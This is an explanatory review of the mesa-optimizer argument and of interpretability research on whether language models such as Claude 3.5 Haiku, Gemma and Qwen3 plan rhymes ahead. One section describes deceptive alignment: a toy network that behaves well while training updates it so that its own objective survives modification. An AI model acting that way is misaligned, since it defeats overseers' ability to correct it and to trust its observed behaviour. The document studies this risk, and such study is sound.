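# Goal-conditioned generation and search-based planning in mesa-optimizer arguments

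## The search assumption in the mesa-optimizer argument

Mesa-optimization is a hypothetical outcome of machine learning in which a trained neural network is itself an optimizer, meaning that when it runs, it searches for outputs or plans that score well on some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They argued that training could produce such a network without anyone intending it, and that its objective could differ from the one its programmers used in training. They expected this mainly in systems more advanced than any in 2019.

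Some of what researchers have found inside language models resembles planning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When the model continues a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it represents the word "rabbit" internally before writing any of the second line, which then ends in "rabbit". Whether that makes the model a mesa-optimizer depends on how it produced the second line. It might have drafted several possible lines internally, scored them and kept the best. Or training might have left it with a direct route from a first line ending in "grab it" to a second line ending in "rabbit", with no drafting or scoring. Either process could produce the same couplet, but only the first is a search, which the 2019 argument assumes.

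### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". That one sentence contains four requirements:

- There is a space of candidates, which may be outputs, plans, policies or strategies.
- The system explicitly represents an objective, meaning a rule that ranks some candidates above others.
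- The system evaluates candidates against that objective.
- The scores decide the result. The system produces a given output because that candidate scored well.

A network can meet only some of these conditions. For example, it could represent two possible rhyme words at once but never compare them.

Under this definition, an optimizer can consider candidates one after another and compare each only with its near neighbours. Learning algorithms count as optimizers, and the usual one, gradient descent, works this way. It holds one setting of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine the network's behaviour), calculates which small change would reduce the error, makes that change and repeats. A more obvious case is TreeQN, an agent that learns from rewards and whose designers built a tree search into the network. It predicts the states that its actions would lead to and uses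 those predictions to estimate what each action is worth.

What a system achieves does not show whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; a human designer found it by searching among possible tools. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and contrasted it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which lets an observer attribute goals to anything if doing so helps predict its behaviour. The mechanistic definition makes the claim hard to check. The 2019 paper concedes this, noting that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists and that networks are difficult to interpret. In particular, nobody has a sharp test for whether an objective is "explicitly" represented or merely implicit in the weights.

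### The objectives involved

The training process, usually gradient descent, is the base optimizer. It selects between possible networks by a criterion that Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective, such as the reward an agent collects or the accuracy of a language model's next-word predictions. If the trained network runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", the counterpart of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select between its possible outputs. Programmers do not write this objective, and a network that does not search does not have one.

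A system's behavioural objective is the goal an observer could infer from its behaviour alone. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's actions to a reward that would explain them. Everything has a behavioural objective, even if it is trivial. For example, a bottle cap's behavioural objective could assign 1 to whatever bottle caps do and 0 to anything else. Saying that a network has a mesa-objective is a much stronger claim, because it is about the computation that produces the behaviour.

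The paper's example of a mismatch is an agent trained to navigate mazes, with a reward for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores throughout training. If the agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may go to the blue doors, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned. It may instead go to the red objects, in which case they call it pseudo-aligned, because its objective agreed with the base objective only on the training data. It may also get lost. The pseudo-aligned agent is the worrying one because it still navigates well. Its behaviour alone would not reveal whether it compares routes by where they end or has learned to turn towards anything red.

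### The risk argument, step by step

The argument from search to danger runs as follows.

1. Training finds a network that searches. Gradient descent looks for weights that score well on the base objective, and for some tasks the network it arrives at runs a search of its own.
2. Training does not set the objective of that search directly. It scores only what the network puts out.
3. Several different objectives lead to equally good outputs on the training data.
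4. The mesa-objective may therefore differ from the base objective while the network performs well in training.
5. After training, the network meets new situations in which the two objectives favour different actions.
6. The search still works in those situations, so the network competently pursues the wrong objective.

Hubinger and colleagues express the second step as two nested maximisations, on the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best possible policy for its own objective:

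$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. The mesa-objective appears only in the second expression. Training adjusts the weights based on the policy, regardless of which objective produced it.

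The third step uses an imagined environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective depends only on the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and a network that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot favour one over the other. The timing of the reward could distinguish the two objectives, since it arrives with the light and not with the press, but selection on outputs doesn't use that information.

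Hubinger and colleagues call a more alarming version of the argument deceptive alignment. If the mesa-objective concerns outcomes beyond the next weight update, and the network has a model of what training selects for and expects the threat of modification to end, then it can preserve the mesa-objective by behaving well during training. Their toy case has five episodes, with weight updates after only the first two. Training rewards going to corner A, while the mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. A network that heads for B immediately gets there once before training corrects it, while one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times. Deceptive alignment demands more of the search than the maze does, because the search must consider consequences several episodes ahead.

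The argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. This matters because the paper's ultimate worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. The footnote calls the assumption reasonable but adds that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". Both doubts matter for anyone examining a real model. If search is unnecessary, a network could coherently pursue a bad objective without it, so proof that a model does not search would be weak reassurance. If search is insufficient, a network could search in separate situations, such as choosing a rhyme or a chess move, without any objective that carries over from one to another. Finding search in such a network would be little evidence of danger.

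### Why training might produce search

The argument begins with a prediction about training, for which Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons. One is that search works well on varied problems. They measure optimization in bits, with one bit for each halving of the remaining options. Training can use its bits to tune the network's responses in advance, or to build a network that does some of the selecting itself when a problem arrives.

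Suppose a task contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can apply x bits of search to each problem costs f(x). Training spreads what is left over all N situations, so the total optimization that each situation receives is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and search raises the total only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and the total rises from 100 bits to 125. With 1,000 situations, the best choice is to devote all of P to search, which yields 100 bits, compared with 10 from tuning alone.

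Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its biggest simplification is that the situations have nothing in common. Because sentences in a language have a great deal in common, tuning that helps with one will help with many others, which reduces the advantage of search.

The other reason is compression, since training tends to favour simpler networks and a short search procedure can replace a very long list of responses. For example, listing every turn of one long maze takes a long description, while a general method for solving mazes has a fairly short one. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze after training on only one. Similarly, chess and Go have an enormous number of positions, but one high-level strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works across them.

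The paper also describes pressures against search. Many models of the time used far more computation in training than in running, which favours ready-made heuristics. Penalties on running time also count against search. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm that doesn't improve performance until most of its parts are in place. Memory, however, favours search because a network that carries information from one step to the next has longer to complete a search. In their conclusion, Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as "still only speculative".

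Some later restatements drop the caution. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance framework, states as fact that gradient descent on diverse tasks prefers compact algorithms with their own internal search. That was a hypothesis in 2019, and restating it adds no evidence. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says more carefully that internal search can be advantageous for a model, and explicitly extends the argument to next-word prediction. The 2019 paper dealt mostly with agents that learn from rewards. It also suggested that systems that learn from human-generated data might become optimizers, because people often act as optimizers and a network that models them well might reuse the same machinery for its own optimization.

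### How researchers test what a network computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. Most current models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a block called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to what is already there. Leaving out some scaling operations, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

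$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h′ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. Because layers add to the stream, later layers can read what earlier ones wrote, and attention heads can carry it forward to later tokens. A word that the model represents at a line break can in this way influence a word it writes at the end of the line.

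Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, typically directions in the space of activity that correspond to one recognisable concept. A "rabbit" feature would be strongly active where the concept is present. The definition that Barez and colleagues adopt also requires a feature to causally affect what the model does.

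The easiest way to look for such information is with a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activity. To look for planned rhymes, a researcher could record the activity at the line break in thousands of couplets, train a probe to predict the last word of the second line, and test it on new couplets. High accuracy would show that the activity contains information about the coming word, but not that the model uses it. Accuracy is especially hard to interpret for rhymes, because the end of the first line already narrows down the end of the second, and a probe with enough capacity could work out the rhyme itself. A standard precaution against overpowered probes is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones, but this does not test whether the model uses the information.

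Answering this question requires an intervention. In steering, a researcher adds a direction v, scaled by a chosen strength α, to the model's activity h while it generates text, so that h becomes h + αv. For example, steering along a direction connected with refusing requests strongly changes how readily a model refuses. In activation patching, the researcher copies the activity at a chosen layer and position from one run into another and checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". They suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had identified in a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

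A probe could have detected Texas in the first prompt, but only the swap shows that the answer depended on it. Causal tests are therefore stronger evidence than probes, though they also have weaknesses. Steering can disturb several features at once. Removing a piece of information may change nothing even when the model normally uses it, because another pathway carries a copy. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which examines hidden reasoning about chess, applies six types of intervention. It treats any single type as weak evidence, since the effect may come from the particular way the researcher corrupted the activity.

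Even a clean causal result does not identify an algorithm. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's methodological advice to treat patching as evidence that some activity contributes to an output under a particular set-up, not as a full account of how the model works. If changing the activity for "rabbit" changes the line, that activity helped cause the line, but the model may have scored a dozen alternatives first or scored none.

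## How Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word and writes toward it

In a case study called "Planning in Poems", Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found that important parts of the computation behind "rabbit" took place at the line break. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write sensible words until it neared the end of the line, and only then look for a word that both fit the sentence and rhymed with "grab it". In that case, the network would contain two parallel paths that meet at the last word, one promoting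 words that make sense and the other promoting words that rhyme.

### How an attribution graph is built

The evidence begins with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method.

Researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises activating many features at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers work out what a feature represents mainly by reading the texts that activate it.

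They then run the original model on a single prompt and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each attention head draws on each earlier position. The graph treats these patterns as fixed. Wherever the imitation falls short of the real activity, the researchers add an error term to make up the difference. Under these conditions the direct influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

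$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$ on this prompt, and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. Feature $t$ becomes active if $h_t$ passes a threshold. For example, if a feature for a rhyming sound has activity 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, it adds 2 to the "rabbit" feature's input.

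The researchers trace these contributions back from the output word to the prompt and discard the least influential ones. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes in the graph, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. Finally, they group features with related meanings by hand.

The method has three large gaps. It takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph can show that information moved from the line break to a later word, but not why the attention heads moved it. The transcoder also imitates the model imperfectly, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. The missing part enters the graph as error terms that nobody can interpret or trace further back. Finally, the graph includes only active features by default. If the model had completely suppressed a third candidate rhyme, the features for that word would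 be inactive and would not appear. A graph that shows no comparison between rhymes is therefore weak evidence that the model made none.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "rabbit". Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features at the line break for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Other features promote sounds earlier in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab". Just before the rhyme at the end of the second line, the word features at the line break feed into features that promote writing "rabbit".

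In this account, the rhyme words come from adding up cues. A word that matches both "ab" and "it" can get support from both groups of features and so become more active than a word that matches only one. The account has no separate step that proposes words and then checks whether they rhyme, though such a step could exist in a part of the computation it leaves unexplained.

A graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. The researchers tested it by changing activity inside Haiku. At the line break they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sounds, and in other runs they injected features for different words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the probability of the final word.

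Some results of this kind are uninformative. If the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, because the intervention acts through the same fixed connections that the researchers used to draw the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and treat the effects further downstream as the real test. The most informative results in the rhyme study are therefore the changes in the words Haiku wrote.

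The interventions were also stronger than anything that happens in normal use. To change an output, the team often has to set a feature to a negative multiple of its usual activity, because setting it to zero does too little. Injected features often need far more than their typical activity. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the features they found capture only part of each mechanism. The experiments show that the features at the line break can control the rhyme, but they are weaker evidence of how much those features contribute without intervention.

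### Why the line break matters

In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature at each token position in turn, then measured the effect on the final word. Only the intervention at the line break had any effect.

The "green" feature came from a different poem, where it played the same role that "rabbit" plays here. It responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, observe that planning features like these appear simply to represent the word and are not specific to planning. For example, a "rabbit" feature could be active during a story about rabbits without being a plan.

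The feature acts as a target in the couplet because of its position and the way later parts of the computation use it. Adding the "green" feature at the line break made the model more likely to end the line with "green", but adding it just before the last word had no effect. If the feature simply made "green" more likely wherever it was active, the later addition should have worked at least as well. Something in the network therefore treats a word represented at the line break as the word to end on. The attention heads are presumably involved, but the attribution graph does not show how.

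### Writing toward the rhyme

So far the evidence concerns only the last word, and a model could pick its rhyme early and still write the rest of the line without using it. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word.

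Their example of the difference between forward and backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But the model would almost certainly write "is" before the name of any capital, so its representation of "Austin" probably did not cause it to write "is", and the sentence gives no evidence of backward planning.

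Lindsey and colleagues built a second attribution graph for the couplet, tracing back from "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". They found the same "rabbit" features at the line break, where they promote a group of features that are normally active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote words that suited "habit" instead of building a comparison. Maar, Paperno and colleagues quote the resulting line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", in *What's the Plan?* (2026).

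This result meets both conditions. The suppression experiment shows that "rabbit" contributed to the model's choice of "like", even though hungry characters are often compared to something and the model could have written "like" for that reason alone. The new line also reads naturally up to its last word, which would be unlikely if the model had kept the old opening and changed only the rhyme.

The researchers then repeated their interventions and let the model rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared. With that many samples, chance variation is about four percentage points at most. All the samples come from one couplet, however, so they don't show what would happen in other poems.

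To test whether the effect held more widely, the researchers took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once in each poem, that is 35 successes out of 50, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Two of the listed successes are shown here.

| First line | Unaltered second line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
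|---|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the peaceful night | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |

None of the altered lines rhymes with the first line of its poem, so the injected word overrode the rhyme. This matters for whether the model checks its targets at all. Most of the altered lines still make sense. In the first poem, the moonlight falls on a rabbit's path or on a meadow, depending on which word the researchers injected.

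One of the listed successes ends in "hare", not "rabbit". Either the researchers counted near-synonyms or they put the line in the wrong list. In both cases, the "rabbit" feature seems to carry some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling, and the model can write toward that meaning.

The lines also resemble one another. Lindsey and colleagues print four poems, and in three of them the "rabbit" version leads into its ending with "like a", as the original couplet did. Three of the four "green" versions end with "and green", including one about a bot named Claude that tried to be "helpful and green". We would expect this if training had taught the model a few stock phrases for reaching each kind of word. But a search through many possible lines might also settle on these phrases, because they are easy ways to reach the target, so we can't tell from these four poems which explanation is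 right. The poems do show that the altered lines needed no elaborate construction.

### What the researchers' wording adds

Lindsey and colleagues describe these results in terms close to the definition of a mesa-optimizer. They call the words at the line break "candidate" completions, and they write that the model performs "backward planning" from "goal states" and uses representations of its goals "to select for goal-maximizing behavior". Taken literally, that last phrase describes a search, which is more than the experiments measured.

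Features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a line ending in "habit". This is good evidence that the model represented more than one possible ending. The paper also describes the model as "considering multiple alternatives", which suggests that it compared them, but no experiment tested for a comparison. The sounds of the first line might activate both words to different degrees, with the more active one determining the ending. Suppressing "rabbit" would then leave "habit" as the strongest remaining word. A process that scored both words and chose the better one would give the same result.

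The candidates are also single words. At the line break, the study found features for possible endings but no drafts of the lines that would lead to them. The model may not have represented "like" and "starving" until it reached them. Haiku appears to hold alternative plans in parallel by activating several features at once, but Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could represent more complex plans, and they leave open how a model would combine features to do so.

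"Backward" means that the model settles the ending before the words that lead up to it. The computation still runs forward, from the line break to "like" and then to "rabbit". If training has strengthened the connection between "rabbit" at a line break and phrases that introduce a comparison, the model can write toward "rabbit" without working out which earlier words would lead there.

In the paper's other example of working backwards, which has a similar structure, the model has to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it cannot easily compute, by 5. The user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gives 0.8 as the cosine, and its attribution graph contains features for dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing those features makes 0.8 less likely. The model does derive an earlier step from the desired answer, but it does so with a single division, which leaves no alternatives to choose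 between.

Anthropic uses even stronger wording in its summary, where it describes Claude as "thinking" of rhymes before it starts the line. It concludes from the "habit" and "green" experiments that Claude has "adaptive flexibility" and can change its approach when the intended outcome changes. In those experiments, the researchers changed the target. The model showed a real ability to adapt its words to the target it was given, but it did not discover that a target was unworkable and choose another.

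### Limits of the study

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words it plans. Haiku might therefore improvise much of its verse or plan nearly all of it, and the study can't determine which. "About half" is how often the method detected a plan, and the share of poems Haiku planned may be higher.

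The team also reports that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful cases capture only a small part of the mechanism. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and concede that the examples are a biased sample, because they chose ones where the tools worked. One well-tested example is enough to support the claim that Haiku can choose a rhyme early and write toward it, but the low success rate and biased sample greatly weaken any claim about how the model usually writes.

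Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments, because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights. Maar and colleagues, though otherwise impressed by the study, describe its evidence as a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model. Using the same method on other models also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Later studies of open models have therefore often used simpler interventions. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that most of the models they tested take the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, rather than from the line break as Haiku does.

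## Whether other language models plan rhymes the same way

Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent a particular rhyme word at the line break and write toward it. Four studies have looked for the same behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, and most of those models seem to rhyme in a simpler way. After reading "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model could do any of three things:

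- Read the constraint from the input. The model sets no target in advance. Near the end of the second line, it looks back at "grab it" to find the sound it needs.
- Hold a rhyme family. By the line break, the model represents the sound in a form that its later words depend on, but it has not settled on a word.
- Hold a specific word. By the line break, the model represents "rabbit", and its later words depend on that.

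The first line of a couplet determines the rhyme family of the second line but not its last word. If the first line ends with "grab it", a model can represent the rhyme family at the line break just by copying it from those words. The second line could still end with "rabbit" or "habit", so a model that represents "rabbit" must have selected it somehow, and search is one way to do that. Evidence that a model represents a rhyme family is therefore weak evidence of whether it searches.

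### Where the models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest study. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, drawn from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", they had Claude write 105 opening lines. They used 85 of these to calculate the model's average activity at one token near the end of the line. The difference between two families' averages gave them a steering vector from family A to family B:

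$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_B - \bar{h}_A)$$

They added this vector at the same token in each of the 20 remaining first lines and sampled 50 second lines for each. If the first line ends in "brick" but the steered model ends the second with "rain", activity at that token helped determine the rhyme.

Steering worked in every model. In all but the models worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme does without steering. In most models, however, the vector worked only at the last word of the first line. Changing how a model represents "brick" at the word "brick" is much like changing the prompt, so any model that can rhyme will respond, even if it doesn't use the sound until it chooses the rhyming word. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models, but this part of their evidence fits just as well with models reading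 the rhyme sound from the input.

The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. If steering there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that token and used it later. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui got a similar answer from activation patching in 14 models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote five pairs of prompts, with each pair differing only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied the activity at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line came to rhyme with "fear". In Gemma 3 27B, copying the activity at the line break at the best layer redirected 63% of the lines. The effect of copying the rhyme word fell sharply around layer 30 of 62,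 just as the effect of copying the line break rose, which Ma and Rui call a handoff. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B showed no handoff. In both, copying the rhyme word worked at every layer, and copying the line break did almost nothing.

The 63% comes from only five pairs, which ranged from 40% to 90%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. The difference between models is much better established than the exact rate. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at all layers of the line break at once, they redirected 67% of lines in Gemma 3 27B and at most 7% in each of the other 13 models. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on the three largest models with steering vectors for ten rhyme families.

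Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads. At the line break, three of these put at least 95% of their attention on the rhyme word. Changing only what the five heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the full effect. Changing control sets of heads had no effect. The five heads therefore seem only to carry the sound of the first line to a new position, without choosing a word to end the next line.

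### Information that a model holds but does not use

The models without a handoff still carry information about the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word a model would rhyme with, and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Patching shows that only one of the three large models relies on the information the probes detect. Someone who had run only the probes would have missed this and concluded that all three families learn to plan as they grow.

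Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap outside poetry. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from activity at the end of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B the probe did well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.6 to 0.7. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal in any model they tried. The information could be spread over several tokens, in which case changing one would not be enough.

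Hanna and Ameisen also worked out how the look-up happens in Qwen3. They collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics, had five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters complete them, and built attribution graphs for couplets that rhymed. The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near its end, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of verse become active. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the rhyme sound.

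The researchers tested this account by changing the end-of-line features. Activating the features too soon made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens early, and some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that the models had previously rhymed, suppressing the features cut the rhyming rate below 20% in all but the smallest model.

The sample outputs are consistent with this. Given the line "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the four largest Qwen3 models all begin their reply with "A love that", but only the 14-billion-parameter model completes a full rhyme, "A love that grows in tender fruit". The shared opening suits almost any ending, so a model can write it before retrieving the rhyme sound.

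### The dispute over backward planning

Two of the studies disagree about whether the rhyme also shapes the words that lead up to it. Maar and colleagues report such backward planning in all 23 of their models, while Hanna and Ameisen report very little in couplets. Both teams tested Qwen3 models of similar sizes, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement, but differences between their tests can explain much of it.

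Maar and colleagues take a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and delete its last word. They also delete the first line, which would reveal the rhyme, and then have the model fill in the missing word. If the wording leads toward "trick", the model should produce a word from that rhyme family more often than chance. They estimate chance from how often the other nine families appear.

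All 23 models beat chance. Lines that the models wrote under steering led toward the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led toward the original one. For example, Gemma 2 9B follows a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "night", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", and a reader could easily guess "light" from "bathed in a golden" alone.

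Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line unchanged but suppress its rhyme features and amplify those from a different couplet while the model writes a second line. They then remove the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and have the model complete each with the steering still on. If the steered line's wording makes the new rhyme easier to reach, the model should produce that rhyme more often when completing that line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines.

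A modest amount of preparation is hard to detect with this test, partly because the steering itself pushes toward the new rhyme. Suppose the wording of a line multiplies the odds of an "-ight" word by five. If nothing else favours that sound, this could raise its probability from 5% to 21%. If steering has already raised the probability to 90%, the same wording raises it only to 98%. Steering was not that strong on average, but it may have almost guaranteed the new rhyme in some couplets and had no effect in others, and in either case the wording would have made little difference.

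The other is that the steering often failed. Even the largest models ended on a perfect rhyme with the new sound only about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for the ordinary rhyme without steering. The rule used to find rhyme features also missed many of them. If the comparison included the lines where steering failed, they would have diluted any effect, because a model would not be expected to prepare for a rhyme it never adopted.

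The test by Maar and colleagues has the opposite weakness, since it may count too much as preparation. An opening line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line that stays on the subject will tend to suggest "night" or "light" even if the model did not plan the rhyme. The steered lines partly address this problem, because their first lines come from another rhyme family. But the steering vector comes from lines that end in words like "night" and "light", so it may encode some of the words' meaning as well as their sound. Maar and colleagues balanced the words in each family, which should reduce this second problem but not eliminate it.

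The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do. Hanna and Ameisen also found that steering changes the words before the rhyme. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, a steered line departs from the original earlier than a line resampled without steering. In both studies, the rhyme has its effect late in the line.

Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads that look back at the rhyme word and the line break. For four couplets, they found a point around the middle of the second line where steering changes the wording. They measured how strongly the model favoured the steered continuation over the original at that point, as a difference in scores. Then they removed the steering vector and changed only the output of the two heads. The share of the steering effect that this recovered is

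$$\frac{d_{\text{heads}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

For the couplet about the brick house, the difference was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed, so changing the two heads reproduced 89% of the steering effect. Across the four couplets, this share ranged from 59% to 93%. The heads attend back throughout the second line, but their output usually matters only toward the end of it.

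The open models probably do some backward planning, mostly over the last few words. That is enough to get from "bathed in a golden" to "light" and to pass the test of Maar and colleagues. But the evidence from Qwen3 counts against the idea that models of that size choose an ending first and build the whole line around it.

### Planning for one particular word

The clearest evidence that open models represent a specific word in advance comes from how they choose between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", so the model has to pick the right article before it writes the noun. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 call for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose with model size and passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters.

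Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures. When the researchers supplied the right article, models with at least 4 billion parameters usually produced the intended noun. In a similar task with "is" and "are", small models could subtract correctly and still write that there "are 1 dog".

In the attribution graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely in cases where the model had got the article wrong. Amplifying random features didn't help. To test whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, the researchers froze all the other features and repeated the interventions. The effects were much weaker, so the noun seems to work partly through intermediate features that promote the right article. These results meet both of the researchers' conditions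 for latent planning, though over a distance of one word.

Maar and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a similar problem, asking how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. When they steered the model toward the answer "1" at the question mark, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they typed "is" into its answer without steering, it never wrote "1". So in this case, steering changed the planned answer, and the verb changed to match. But across all the test questions, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

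These tasks require the model to work out an answer early, but unlike a couplet, they don't require it to choose among several good ones. The description leaves little doubt that the word is "accountant", and the subtraction has only one right answer.

When several rhyming words would fit, steering has only weak control over which one the model chooses. Maar and colleagues steered Gemma models between "light" and "night", which belong to the same rhyme family, so only the word could change. Steering at the line break shifted a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They used a single test line and calculated the vectors from a handful of prompts, so the effect may be weak partly because the vectors were poor. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges in larger models.

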